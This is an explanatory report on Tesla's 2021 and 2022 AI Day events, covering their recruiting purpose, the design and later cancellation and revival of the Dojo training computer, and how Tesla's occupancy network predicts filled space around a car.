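# Tesla's AI Days of 2021 and 2022: Dojo, Optimus and the recruiting pitch

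## What were Tesla's AI Days, and why were they called recruiting events?

Tesla's AI Days were two long public presentations that the electric-car maker gave in Palo Alto, California, on 19 August 2021 and 30 September 2022. At both, engineers explained the software that helps Tesla's cars drive, the computer the company was building to develop that software, and its work on a humanoid robot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the purpose was to recruit engineers. This was an unusual reason to stream hours of technical talks to the public, and some of the press did not believe it.

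### Tesla in 2021

Tesla sold two driver-assistance products at the time. Autopilot, the simpler one, kept a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. Full Self-Driving (FSD) cost extra and was also meant to drive on city streets. About 2,000 customers had the test version of FSD in 2021 and 160,000 had it a year later, according to *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022). Despite its name, FSD needed a driver ready to take over at any moment.

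Both products rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers more than from hand-written rules. During training, computers in a data centre go through recorded driving and adjust those numbers until the network's output matches the right answers. Inference is running the finished network on new input, which a Tesla does on a computer inside the car. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, said at the first event that camera images arrive about 36 times a second, so inference has to handle a new set roughly every 28 milliseconds. Training could take more than a month for some networks, and Tesla wanted to shorten that.

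The company also had a credibility problem. In 2019 Musk had promised a million robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) by the end of 2020, and Engadget's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot is just another Tesla publicity stunt* brought up the promise again after the first AI Day. Krisher and O'Brien (2022) pointed out in *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* that Tesla was still testing the cars in the autumn of 2022. In August 2021, days before the first event, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Autopilot because cars using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on the road.

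### The two programmes

Tesla's recording of the first event, *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), lasts 183 minutes, but Musk doesn't appear until 47 minutes in, when he apologises for technical trouble. Karpathy then spent about 24 minutes on how the car turns eight camera views into a three-dimensional picture of the road. Colleagues spent another half hour on route planning, the labelling of training data, simulation and the hardware in the car. The presentation on Dojo, the training computer that Tesla was building around its own chip, lasted 20 minutes. The robot segment lasted less than eight minutes, including an appearance by a dancer in a robot costume. Audience questions filled the last 50 minutes and ranged from how Dojo was cooled to whether a printed photograph could fool the cameras.

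The 2022 event took place at 1501 Page Mill Road. It was full, with a waiting list, according to Tesla North's *How to Watch Tesla’s AI Day 2022 Livestream, Start Time 6:15pm PDT* (2022). The video *Tesla AI Day 2022* runs for three hours and 23 minutes. The robot came first this time. It was now called Optimus and had working prototypes, and Tesla's engineers spent about an hour on its knees, hands and balance. They then covered FSD, including a new vision method called the occupancy network, followed by Dojo. Questions again took up most of the final hour.

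### Was it really about recruiting?

On 21 June 2021, before Tesla had set a date, Musk suggested holding an AI Day in a tweet reproduced in Stark's *Trendspotting* (2021). He promised an update on training and inference and ended with "Purpose is recruiting." According to notes by a viewer, pharath, Musk opened the event by encouraging anyone who wanted to solve real-world AI problems to consider joining Tesla. The engineer who presented Dojo finished by saying that Tesla was "recruiting heavily for all of these areas", and Musk ended the robot segment with "join our team and help build this". In the video's description, Tesla also invited viewers to join and linked to its AI page. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla’s AI Day* (2021) listed the fields in which Tesla wanted people: computer hardware, neural networks, autonomy algorithms, code foundations, evaluation infrastructure and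 the robot.

Before the second event, Musk repeated that it was meant for experts and possible recruits more than for the wider public, Electrek reported. The event mostly matched that description. McLellan, writing on the blog of the chip-design software company Cadence, thought the talks were far too technical for Wall Street. He saw only engineers on stage, with no marketing staff and no lawyer limiting the answers, and many of the questioners were students. He also noticed how much Tesla disclosed. Most companies would treat such details as trade secrets, and revealing them to competitors makes more sense if the audience includes potential recruits who can judge the work.

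The best evidence that the AI Days were recruiting events may be a flyer that Tesla (2022) issued within four weeks of the 2022 event. The flyer, which would have been of no use to investors or car buyers, advertised six online talks to students, on Autopilot's vision, Optimus, planning, deployment, learning from the fleet of customers' cars, and training infrastructure. It also said when applications would open for the next year's internships.

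The events plainly had a wider aim too. The recording of the first has drawn about 2.6 million views, far more than any plausible pool of applicants. Musk's first point that evening was that Tesla is much more than an electric-car company, which is a message for shareholders as much as for programmers. In 2022 he described the purpose as showing Tesla's "immense depth and breadth" in AI, computing hardware and robotics, according to Crider, a Tesla shareholder who covered the event for the news site Teslarati. Hetzner (2022), in *Elon Musk delays Tesla's A.I. Day*, reported that Musk had postponed that event so that his engineers could finish work on the robot. A working robot helps to attract roboticists, but Tesla could have gone ahead without one if it only wanted applications.

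Several journalists read the 2021 robot as a bid for headlines. *Dances With Robots*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave that as Musk's reason for teasing the robot. VICE recalled Musk's testimony in an unrelated court case that Tesla can do without paid advertising because "if we are entertaining, then people will write stories about us".

CleanTechnica's *What Do Robotics Experts Think Of Tesla's Optimus Robot?* (2022) reports criticism from Evan Ackerman, a senior editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He found part of the 2022 material on the robot's movement very basic, and thought Tesla's engineers talked as if they had discovered it themselves. CleanTechnica's writer, who generally admires Tesla, agreed that this was strange material to present to the specialists the company hoped to hire.

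Still, publicity and recruiting are hard to separate. A livestream reaches engineers who are not looking for a job and students who will be looking in two years. The technical talks were probably meant mainly for recruiting, while the robot also had to appeal to the general public and investors.

### What Tesla offered

The pitch was mainly about speed. In June 2021 Musk wrote, in a second tweet quoted by Electrek, that Tesla was the "fastest path to deploying your ideas in real life". The claim had some basis, because Tesla made the cars and the computers inside them, collected video from its customers, and could send new software to cars already on the road. An engineer with a better way to detect kerbs would not have to persuade another company to adopt it. Ackerman had doubts about the robot, but he could see why someone starting a career in robotics would want to work at Tesla, where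 the hardware changed quickly and, he assumed, resources were almost unlimited.

Musk also offered a grander reason. In 2021 he argued that the economy is at bottom labour, so a robot that could do physical work might remove any limit on the economy's size. Physical work would become a choice, and he thought a universal basic income would be necessary in the long term. "But not right now because this robot doesn't work," he added. By 2022 he was promising "a future of abundance" without poverty. At its December 2026 shareholder meeting, Tesla restated its mission as building a world of extraordinary abundance, and Musk spoke of a universal high income, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting.

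Musk also brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Elon Musk Buried The Lede On Tesla AI Day* (Pressman, 2022) reports a single remark by Musk at the second event that Dojo might eventually make AGI possible. Pressman, whose family business sells Tesla accessories, called the remark both mind-blowing and somewhat ominous. *Tesla AI Could Play a Role in AGI, Especially with Tesla Bot*, on the fan site Tesmanian, gives Musk's reasoning that Tesla's AI could contribute because it trains against the outside world. The argument is thin because it gives a reason to think that cars and robots supply data that text does not, but no reason to think that this data is what AGI still requires. The remark did make sense as a recruiting pitch, since the people Tesla wanted could also go to laboratories, such as OpenAI, whose stated goal was AGI.

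### Safety, and who controls Tesla

At the first event, Musk half joked about safety, saying Tesla was designing the robot so that a person could run away from it and "most likely overpower it", with a top speed of about five miles an hour. Later, when asked about factories, he gave a more serious reason for building it. He said Tesla was already making most of the parts and someone else would build such a robot if Tesla did not, so it should go ahead "and make sure it's safe". He then immediately discussed the difficulty of mass production.

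Musk went further in 2022. He said Tesla had to avoid going down "the Terminator path" and that its safeguards would include a stop button nobody could tamper with, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Dawn's *No Terminator* (2022). Digital Trends' *Tesla AI Day 2022* reported that during the questions he supported a government agency to oversee AI. Pressman compared such a body with the US regulators for road safety and for food and drugs. At Tesla's Investor Day in 2023, Musk again asked for a regulatory authority, called AI "quite dangerous technology" and said he feared he had done some things to accelerate it, as quoted in SlashGear's *Elon Musk Sounds The Alarm On AI*.

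His other safeguard was that Tesla is publicly traded, so shareholders could hold it to account if they thought it was acting irresponsibly. "It's very important that I can't just do what I want," Musk said in the same Agence France-Presse report, and he called Tesla's structure ideal for that.

Later events count against this argument. By early 2024 Musk had threatened to develop AI outside Tesla unless the board approved a pay package that would give him 25% control, according to *Elon Musk says he’s increasing salaries for Tesla engineers* (Hetzner, 2024). Hetzner also cited a court ruling on Musk's earlier pay, which found that he regularly used Tesla's resources for his other companies and that no director challenged him over it. In 2025, before another vote on his pay, Musk said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" without "strong influence" over the company, according to an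 account on the investment app Longport. In September 2026 the US securities regulator cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes small investors' shares with the board, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026).

With a quarter of the votes, Musk could still lose a shareholder vote. But in 2022 he presented the shareholders' power to overrule him as a protection for the public, and three years later he in effect complained that they had too much of that power.

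### Did the pitch work?

Tesla does not appear to have published how many people applied or took jobs because of either event, and press reports from the time give no such numbers. There is only opinion, mostly from the days after the events.

The most favourable assessment came from Dennis Hong, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, and attended in 2022. He said AI Day was really a recruitment event and "in that sense" a big success. His view carries some weight because he knows the people Tesla was trying to reach. But he was writing within a day, before any hiring could have followed, and he was not a detached observer. He disclosed that he had until then been in an unexplained "sensitive position" regarding Optimus, and said he no longer had official ties to the team. Liang (2022), in *Tesla's AI Day Was a Success*, was more careful, saying that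 the event had been very good for publicity, which Tesla hoped would attract talent. The roboticist Cynthia Yeung was unimpressed and advised Tesla to "Hire some PhDs".

Tesla also had trouble keeping its AI engineers. Karpathy, who had the longest technical slot in 2021, was no longer Tesla's head of AI by the second event, which he followed from outside the company, according to Teslarati. In April 2024 Ethan Knight became the fourth Tesla engineer to join xAI, the AI company that Musk had founded separately. Musk defended the move by saying that Knight had been about to leave for OpenAI anyway, and that OpenAI was offering Tesla's engineers enormous pay and had recruited a few of them. He raised the pay of Tesla's AI engineers, on condition that they met progress milestones.

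The four people were a small part of a team that Musk put at more than 200. Some small shareholders were bothered by where they went, because Musk had used Tesla's stage to recruit engineers and was now taking some of them for his own private company. Hetzner also doubted Musk's account. Blaming OpenAI gave Musk an excuse for the moves and implied that Tesla's staff were good enough for the leading AI laboratory to want them.

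Near the end of the 2022 event, Musk said that Tesla would try to hold an AI Day every year and perhaps start a monthly podcast. Hong signed off by looking forward to AI Day 2023. Tesla seems not to have held that event or any later AI Day. In August 2026, the 2022 event was still at the top of the running coverage on Electrek's *Tesla AI Day 2022* page. Tesla kept recruiting at smaller events. In the autumn of 2025, it advertised three talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on self-driving, simulation and the humanoid robot. In the notice on its *AI & Robotics* page, Tesla told students how their work could "make real-world impact" and gave them until 2 November to apply.

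## How was the Dojo computer meant to work, and what became of it?

Tesla designed Dojo, its training computer, from the chip up. The company began using a first version in 2023, closed the project in August 2025 and restarted it in January 2026. The Dojo chip it now plans drops the main idea of the one it presented at AI Day.

### Why Tesla wanted its own machine

Musk first talked about Dojo in April 2019. At the first AI Day, project leader Ganesh Venkataramanan said Musk had asked "a few years back" for a super-fast training computer, according to a transcript on the technology site TweakTown. Tesla already owned thousands of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for training because they do many simple calculations at once. Training was still slower than Tesla wanted.

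Tesla designed Dojo around the links between its processors, because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. When thousands of processors train one neural network, each handles part of the job and has to keep exchanging results with the others, so buying more GPUs helps less than one might expect. Venkataramanan said that adding computing power was easy, adding bandwidth (how much data the links carry each second) was very difficult, and reducing latency (how long the data takes to arrive) was extremely difficult.

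In July 2023 Musk said Dojo wouldn't be necessary if Nvidia could deliver enough chips, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion* (2023). So Dojo was also at least partly insurance against a chip shortage, and that insurance would be worth less once Nvidia could meet demand.

### From one core to an ExaPOD

The smallest unit is a core, which Tesla called a training node. The engineers set its size by how far a signal can travel in one tick of a two-gigahertz clock. They filled that area with wiring, then added arithmetic units, a small programmable processor and 1.25 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. Each core can do 256 multiplications and 256 additions per tick. At two billion ticks a second, that comes to 1.024 teraflops.

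A D1 chip has 354 usable cores, arranged in a grid on 645 square millimetres of silicon. Fast links line all four edges, so D1s can sit side by side and pass data directly to each other. Tesla mounted 25 of them in a five-by-five square to make a training tile. Data moves sideways through the tile, while power comes in from below and heat leaves at the top. A tile is about 20 centimetres across and draws 15 kilowatts, several times as much as a household oven.

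The rest of the computer is built by combining many of these cores. The table's figures are multiples of those for one core and use peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy.

| Unit | Made of | Peak speed (16-bit) | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | | 1.024 teraflops | 1.25 MB |
| D1 chip | 354 cores | 362 teraflops | 440 MB |
| Training tile | 25 chips | 9.05 petaflops | 11 GB |
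| Tray | 6 tiles | 54 petaflops | 66 GB |
| Cabinet | 2 trays | 109 petaflops | 132 GB |
| ExaPOD | 10 cabinets | 1.09 exaflops | 1.3 TB |

Tesla rates the D1 chip at 362 teraflops in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, a set of slides by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma, and this matches the total for 354 cores at 1.024 teraflops each. Some accounts give 376, an error that is easy to miss because 3,000 chips at either speed come to about 1.1 exaflops, the total Tesla advertised. Other reports give 9 petaflops for a single chip, but that is the figure for a tile of 25 chips.

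At the first AI Day, all of this was a plan except for one tile. Tesla had received its first working tile the week before and had used it to run minGPT, a small language model written by Karpathy.

### What Tesla left out

An ordinary processor keeps most of its data in a large, slow main memory and copies what it needs into small, fast stores called caches. If two cores hold copies of the same number and one changes it, the hardware has to correct or discard the other copy, which is called maintaining cache coherency. With virtual memory, each program uses its own set of addresses, which the hardware translates into real memory locations. Both features make programming easier, but they need circuits and bookkeeping that get harder to manage as a machine grows.

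Dojo did without caches. Each core worked directly from its own 1.25 megabytes of memory, and software had to fetch anything else with explicit instructions. Emil Talpes, who presented the processor at the Hot Chips conference in August 2022, said such mechanisms "do not scale very well". Tesla relied instead on fast memory spread across the whole machine, with links about ten times as fast as in a typical system of this kind. Hackaday's *Tesla's Dojo is an interesting CPU design* (2022) explains that a chip without caches needs no circuits to track copies of data, so the cores can be smaller and more of them fit.

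The design sacrificed memory capacity. An ExaPOD would have 1.3 terabytes of SRAM, plus 13 terabytes of slower shared memory at the edges of the grid, while Tesla's largest Nvidia cluster had 5,760 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or about 460 terabytes. Training has to keep a network's adjustable numbers in memory, along with many intermediate results. A trillion adjustable numbers at two bytes each would alone take up 2 terabytes, more than an ExaPOD's SRAM could hold.

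The chip research firm SemiAnalysis considered this a serious flaw. In August 2021, its article *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* called the core "woefully unequipped" for the speed Tesla wanted and pointed to Graphcore, a British chip company whose products had performed poorly for the same reason. The objection applies most strongly to very large language models. Tesla's driving networks were presumably much smaller because they had to fit on a computer in a car, though video produces plenty of intermediate data.

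Dojo was also hard to program. Talpes and colleagues warned in their slides that packets of data can arrive out of order, so software has to count them before using them. A chip edge carries 2 terabytes a second inside a tile but only 900 gigabytes a second where it leaves the tile, and Tesla told programmers to keep most traffic local. In 2021 Venkataramanan had promised a million cores with "uniform bandwidth". According to Hackaday, debugging was awkward too, because it could be unclear which instruction had caused a fault.

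Tesla's answer was a compiler, a program that would divide up a neural network and place the pieces on the cores, so that researchers would hardly have to change their code. SemiAnalysis didn't believe this and expected researchers to do part of the work by hand. Other companies had struggled for years to write such software for chips that already existed, and Tesla's engineers conceded during the audience questions that they had not solved the problem.

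### Was it faster than the computer Tesla already had?

The planned ExaPOD had about 60% of the peak speed of the cluster of 5,760 Nvidia A100 GPUs that was already running. Nvidia put that cluster at 1.8 exaflops, which works out at 312 teraflops per GPU, the A100's rated peak in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Tesla's figure of 1.1 exaflops for an ExaPOD is also for BF16 (or for Tesla's own 8-bit format, which runs at the same speed), so the two figures are comparable.

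The D1's peak speed was only 16% higher than the A100's, yet Venkataramanan promised four times the performance at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt, and a machine a fifth of the size. An advantage that large had to come from cheaper hardware, or from links good enough to keep the cores busy when GPUs would be idle. Nobody could check the claim yet, because Tesla had only one tile on a test bench.

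Comparisons with the world's supercomputers caused more confusion, because scientists rank those machines by 64-bit arithmetic. Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla begins installing Dojo supercomputer cabinets, trips local substation* (2022) estimated that Tesla's A100 cluster would reach about 82 petaflops on that test, less than a twentieth of its BF16 figure. The gap between the two measures also invalidates the idea that Dojo would be twice as fast as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the ranking with 442 petaflops in 2021. In TechRepublic's *Tesla’s Dojo is impressive, but it won’t transform supercomputing* (2021), Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner said that most scientific computing needs 64-bit numbers and that Dojo's lower precision limited it largely to AI.

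Raden (2021), in *Tesla's Dojo supercomputer*, tried to correct for the difference in number formats by cutting Dojo's speed to about 69 petaflops, which would put it between sixth and ninth in the world. But his figure is close to what 3,000 D1s could do with 32-bit numbers, and the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. Tesla listed no 64-bit format for the D1's arithmetic, so Dojo had no place in the ranking. Raden's general verdict that "press conferences don't amount to field victories" has held up better than his estimate.

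SemiAnalysis was more enthusiastic than either, despite its objections. In an earlier article, *Tesla Dojo*, it judged the tile far ahead of anything from Nvidia or the AI chip start-ups. In the article that criticised Dojo's memory, it also addressed the question semiconductor professionals were asking most, which was how anyone could recover the cost of designing a chip from only 3,000 copies. SemiAnalysis argued that Dojo would repay the money ten times over if it brought forward a working self-driving car by even six months. That holds only if a shortage of computing power was holding Tesla back, and SemiAnalysis called self-driving "mainly a software problem" in the same article.

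### The 2022 update

By the second AI Day, Tesla had gone from a single tile to a complete cabinet, and said it was building a tile a day. At that rate, the 120 tiles in an ExaPOD would take four months, which fits its promise of a first ExaPOD in the first quarter of 2023. It planned seven ExaPODs in Palo Alto, with a combined capacity of about 7.7 exaflops.

During a test earlier in 2022, Tesla's equipment drew 2.3 megawatts before it tripped a substation, and the city called Tesla. (Data Center Dynamics puts the substation in San Jose, while Electrek (2022) puts it in Palo Alto.) A cabinet needs more than 200 kilowatts, so the test load was roughly one ExaPOD. The engineers also said that some chips failed because nearby capacitors vibrated and disturbed the oscillators that kept time for them, and Tesla had to change both parts.

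Tesla now compared Dojo with Nvidia's hardware more specifically, saying that one tile matched six GPU boxes and cost less than one of them. It also said that training runs of more than a month would take less than a week. If each box held eight A100s, as in Tesla's own cluster, six boxes had a peak of 15 petaflops against the tile's 9. To match them, the tile would have to reach a share of its peak about 1.7 times as high as the GPUs did. This is believable for work that involves a lot of communication between chips, which is what Tesla built Dojo for.

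Tesla also said four cabinets could replace 72 racks with more than 4,000 GPUs in labelling training data, as McLellan noted. How impressive this is depends on which GPUs Tesla meant. If it meant A100s, the claim is remarkable, because four cabinets have only a third of their combined peak performance. But Tesla also owned about 4,000 V100s, an older Nvidia model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*. The V100's 16-bit peak is about 125 teraflops, so 4,000 of them come to 500 petaflops, close to the four cabinets' 434. If Tesla meant those, Dojo would have saved a lot of floor space without being especially efficient. Tesla does not seem to have published a test that outsiders could repeat.

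The most admiring review came between the conference and AI Day. In *Inside Tesla's Innovative And Homegrown "Dojo" AI Supercomputer*, a piece for the trade publication The Next Platform, Prickett Morgan (2022) called the design elegant and thorough, and was struck most by what the engineers had left out. He noticed how many of them came from the chip company AMD. However, he was judging the architecture before Tesla had presented its performance figures.

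Musk said Dojo might make sense as an online service, like Amazon's cloud business, that would let others train models faster and for less money. Tesla also planned a new generation of Dojo that would be ten times as fast and include a second chip, the D2.

### Production and the $600 billion estimate

The first ExaPOD did not arrive on time. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2023 that faults in the chips and the wider system had spoiled Tesla's attempts to increase production in 2022. Data Center Dynamics' *Tesla is building a Dojo data center at HQ in Austin, Texas* reported that Dojo went into production use in San Jose in the summer of 2023, and that Musk said Tesla would spend "well over $1 billion" on it, including research.

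Byrne reported in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* that Tesla expected Dojo to reach 13 exaflops by the end of 2023 and 100 a year later. At the D1's speed, that would take about 12 ExaPODs and then more than 90. But in August 2023, Tesla also switched on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's next model. Each H100 has a BF16 peak of roughly one petaflop, so the cluster's peak speed equaled that of about nine ExaPODs.

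In September 2023, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Dojo could add about $600 billion to Tesla's market value, and the shares jumped. Some accounts, including Bellan's *Tesla shuts down Dojo, the AI training supercomputer* (2025), give the figure as $500 billion. The estimate depended on Dojo opening up new markets for Tesla. Climateer Invest's *AI* (2024), a post on an investment blog, praised Tesla for being able to afford such a computer and having the driving data to run on it, but called the extra value "still an open question".

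Musk was less confident than Morgan Stanley, which had estimated that Dojo could bring $600 billion in value. In January 2024 he called it "a long shot worth taking because the payoff is potentially very high", and said success was not highly probable. Investors would have had to discount the bank's estimate heavily for the chance of failure. Bellan writes that talk of Dojo faded from August 2024.

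The machine apparently never came close to its planned size. The chip analysis site XPU.pub (2025) described the first version's deployments as small. It left open whether the tile was groundbreaking engineering or a kludge, and said the two could be nearly indistinguishable.

### Why Tesla closed it

In the summer of 2025 Musk still sounded committed to Dojo. Electrek (2025) quoted him as saying "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great," and he expected a second cluster to be running "at scale" in 2026. About a month later, on 7 August, Bloomberg reported that he had ordered the project shut down.

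Bloomberg News reported in *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* that Peter Bannon, who then led Dojo, was leaving. About 20 of his staff had recently left for DensityAI, a new company, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects. Venkataramanan had founded DensityAI with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering, according to The Decoder. Chang had presented Dojo's power and cooling system in 2022. Tesla planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing and on Samsung for making chips, according to Reuters' *Tesla disbands Dojo supercomputer team, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

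Musk explained that Tesla had been developing two quite different kinds of AI chip, one for Dojo and the other, named AI5 and AI6, for inference in cars and robots. In a post quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that it made no sense to divide resources between them and that the inference chips would be "at least pretty good for training". Two days later he added that Dojo 2 was "an evolutionary dead end" once all paths led to the AI6. He said Tesla could put many AI5 or AI6 chips on one board, which would greatly reduce cabling, and that this could be called Dojo 3.

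This makes good economic sense, because a chip that goes into every car and robot spreads its design cost over millions of copies. That answers the question professionals had asked about the D1 in 2021, but it doesn't explain the timing so well. Electrek was sceptical, given what Musk had said a month earlier, and XPU.pub noted that the second-generation chips had only just entered production. Tesla had known for years that it was designing two kinds of chip. The recent change was the departure of about 20 people, which may have been as much a cause of the closure as the AI6 was.

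### The restart

Musk revived Dojo 3 in January 2026, after Tesla had got past its difficulties with the AI5's design, and the new Dojo is to have its own chip after all. In a roadmap published in early November 2026, Tesla dropped the SRAM-centred design for its training chip, now called D3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. The D3 will combine several smaller pieces of silicon with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and holds far more than SRAM can. Nvidia's A100 already had such stacks when Tesla presented the D1. The SRAM design was the most distinctive part of Tesla's original bet, and the change supports what SemiAnalysis had said about memory within a week of the first AI Day.

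Tesla gave no speed, memory size, manufacturing process or date for the D3, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). At least some versions are apparently meant for use in space, where chips must withstand radiation. The AI6, which was supposed to make Dojo unnecessary, has been delayed. In August 2025 Musk expected production in 2027 or 2028, but ServerNews now gives 2029 or 2030.

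For now, Tesla is following Musk's 2025 plan. On 22 November 2026 he said the first AI5 chips would go into Optimus robots and Tesla's training clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*.

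## What is an occupancy network, and could a car's software run a robot?

An occupancy network is a neural network that predicts, from camera images, which parts of the space around a car are filled and how the things filling them are moving. Tesla developed it because its earlier system had to recognise objects, and some objects are very hard to recognise. At the second AI Day, Tesla's engineers said Optimus used the same network. If so, years of work on cars might have given the company a head start in robots.

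### The 2021 system

When Karpathy joined Tesla, about four years before the first AI Day, its networks analysed one image from one camera at a time. That was enough to keep a car in its lane on a motorway, but not for Smart Summon, which Tesla later began developing to make a parked car drive across a car park to its owner. Kerbs that looked fine in the image were badly distorted when the software projected them into three dimensions, because the projection needs an accurate distance for every pixel. A large vehicle could also stretch across five of the eight cameras, so the software had to reconcile five partial estimates.

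Karpathy's solution, explained in *Tesla AI Day 2021*, was to combine the camera views before detecting anything. A network turns each camera's image into features, which are lists of numbers summarising each patch of the image. A transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, then builds a map of the road from above. For each point on the map, it finds the relevant patches from all the cameras and merges their features. It learns these links from data because a fixed geometric rule would fail on a slope or behind a parked van. The cameras sit at slightly different angles in each car, so the software adjusts the images to match one standard virtual camera before the network processes them.

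The system also had a memory. It saved features about every 27 milliseconds, which kept a car on the map while a lorry briefly hid it. It also saved them each time the Tesla had travelled a set distance, so that during a long wait at a red light it would not lose the lane markings it had passed before stopping. With this memory, the speeds estimated from video nearly matched those from radar, and Tesla stopped relying on radar.

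To train such a network, Tesla needed millions of labeled examples, and the labels now had to describe a three-dimensional scene. It employed more than 1,000 people to label data. They marked each object once in three dimensions, and software copied the label into every camera image.

This was still too slow, so Tesla automated much of the work. A car has to estimate another vehicle's speed from what has already happened, but labelling software in a data centre can also use what happened next, and can merge recordings from several cars that drove through the same junction. After snow falling from a truck confused the network, Tesla collected similar clips from customers' cars and labelled 10,000 of them within a week. Ashok Elluswamy, who led planning, automatic labelling and simulation, said people would have needed several months.

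Tesla used simulation for scenes that were rare or too complicated to label, such as a couple and their dog running along a motorway, or hundreds of pedestrians crossing a street. The simulator places every object, so the labels are exact. Tesla had already used about 300 million simulated images in training.

### Why recognising objects was not enough

Most of these labels named a type of thing, such as a car, a pedestrian or a kerb. Suppose an overturned lorry is lying across a motorway. A detector trained on upright lorries receives an image of a large flat roof, with the wheels in the wrong place. It may give a low probability to "lorry" and to every other class, in which case the planning software receives no obstacle. Engineers could add overturned lorries to the training data, but the next obstacle might be a mattress or part of a crane.

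Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, a talk at a computer vision conference three months before the second AI Day, described a case from Tesla's internal testing. Tesla had one network for moving objects, such as vehicles, and was developing another for things like walls and trees. A pickup truck on the road looked like a fence. While it was moving, the system classed it as a truck. After it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the moving-object network stopped counting it as a moving object, though the Tesla still had to avoid it. Elluswamy called sorting all such objects correctly an "impossible fight". People are just as difficult to classify, because a mannequin looks like a pedestrian, and a crouching pedestrian can look like a pile of rubbish from far away.

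Tesla had tried methods that did not need object classes. Marking each pixel as drivable or not did not give the full three-dimensional structure, and a few pixels near the horizon could change a large area of distant road. Estimating a distance for every pixel produced attractive pictures, but straight walls far from the car came out curved. It was also hard to predict anything behind the nearest object.

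### From camera images to filled voxels

The occupancy network begins much as the 2021 system did, by correcting the images for each car's cameras and extracting features. According to 42how's *2022 AI Day* (2022), an account on a car-technology site, Tesla fed in raw 12-bit camera data. This data has 16 times as many brightness levels as an ordinary 8-bit image, and using it saves the time a separate image processor would take.

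The network then combines the views from the eight cameras in three dimensions. Each point now has a height as well as a position on the road, and the network fills it in using relevant features from all the cameras. If the front camera shows one end of the overturned lorry and a side camera shows the other, both contribute to the same block of space. The network starts with a coarse grid because processing long lists of features for every small voxel would take too much computing.

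Next, it lines up the coarse grids from the last few moments. If the Tesla has moved forward by a metre, everything in the older grid has to shift back by a metre. After this correction, a stationary lorry stays in the same place in every grid, while a moving one changes position.

Finally, the network expands the result into a finer grid and predicts the probability that each voxel is filled and its "flow", meaning how its contents are moving. For the lorry, this produces a solid block across the lanes with a speed of zero. The car can brake without a label for the object. If the lorry is still sliding, the flow gives its direction.

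The flow also prevents unnecessary braking. On a motorway, the space just ahead usually contains another car. If the planning software treated that space as permanently filled, the Tesla would slow down for no reason, so the software needs to predict that the car in front will have moved on.

42how describes a harder example that Tesla showed in 2022, an articulated bus pulling away from the roadside. The network first marked the whole bus as stationary, then the front half as moving, and then both halves as moving. Many systems put a rectangular box around each vehicle, but one box fits a bending bus poorly and two may suggest two vehicles. Tesla's network avoided both problems by marking voxels instead of drawing boxes.

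### How fine should the grid be?

Shrinking the voxels quickly increases their number. A hypothetical grid (not based on Tesla's figures) covering 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, with voxels 0.4 metres along each edge, would have 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000, voxels. Halving the edge to 0.2 metres doubles the count in all three directions, so the total rises eightfold to 5.12 million.

At the coarser setting, a lorry body 12 metres long, 4 metres high and 2.5 metres wide would fill about 1,900 voxels, which is more than enough for a car to avoid it. But a kerb 15 centimetres high would take up less than half the height of a voxel.

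Elluswamy said Tesla's network ran within 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, faster than the cameras deliver images. He argued that a grid is more efficient than it seems, because its detail covers the space that matters for driving almost evenly, while an image has many pixels for nearby objects and very few for distant ones. Tesla could also get finer detail only where it needed it. According to 42how, a small additional network could identify what was at any chosen point, including points between voxel centres.

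Tesla trained the network partly on its automatic labels and also borrowed from neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which reconstruct a scene from many photographs. Software can render an image from the predicted scene and compare it with a real image that the network did not receive. Differences between the two show where the prediction was wrong. Elluswamy noted in a thread quoted by Teslarati (2022) that Tesla's network works on new scenes, whereas a typical NeRF has to learn each scene separately.

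In the same thread he said Autopilot prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had floored the accelerator by mistake. This is Tesla's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those crashes the car would have avoided without the occupancy network.

### What came before it and after it

The idea was not entirely Tesla's. Elluswamy acknowledged an earlier research paper, also called *Occupancy Networks*, that tested whether points in three-dimensional space were filled. *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, a set of undated course notes from Deep Data Mining Learning, relates the motion prediction to "occupancy flow", which the driverless-car company Waymo published in 2022. The two are clearly similar, but that doesn't prove Tesla took the idea from Waymo. Tesla's main contribution was probably getting such a method to run in ordinary cars, with training data from a huge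 fleet.

By the following year, Tesla was working on something broader. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* pointed out that smoke occupies space but a car can drive through it, and that a voxel filled by a flying sheet of paper contains no information about the paper's material. Tesla was therefore training a "world model", a network that predicts the next moments of video from all eight cameras. Engineers could specify an action, such as a lane change, and the model would generate what the cameras would probably record.

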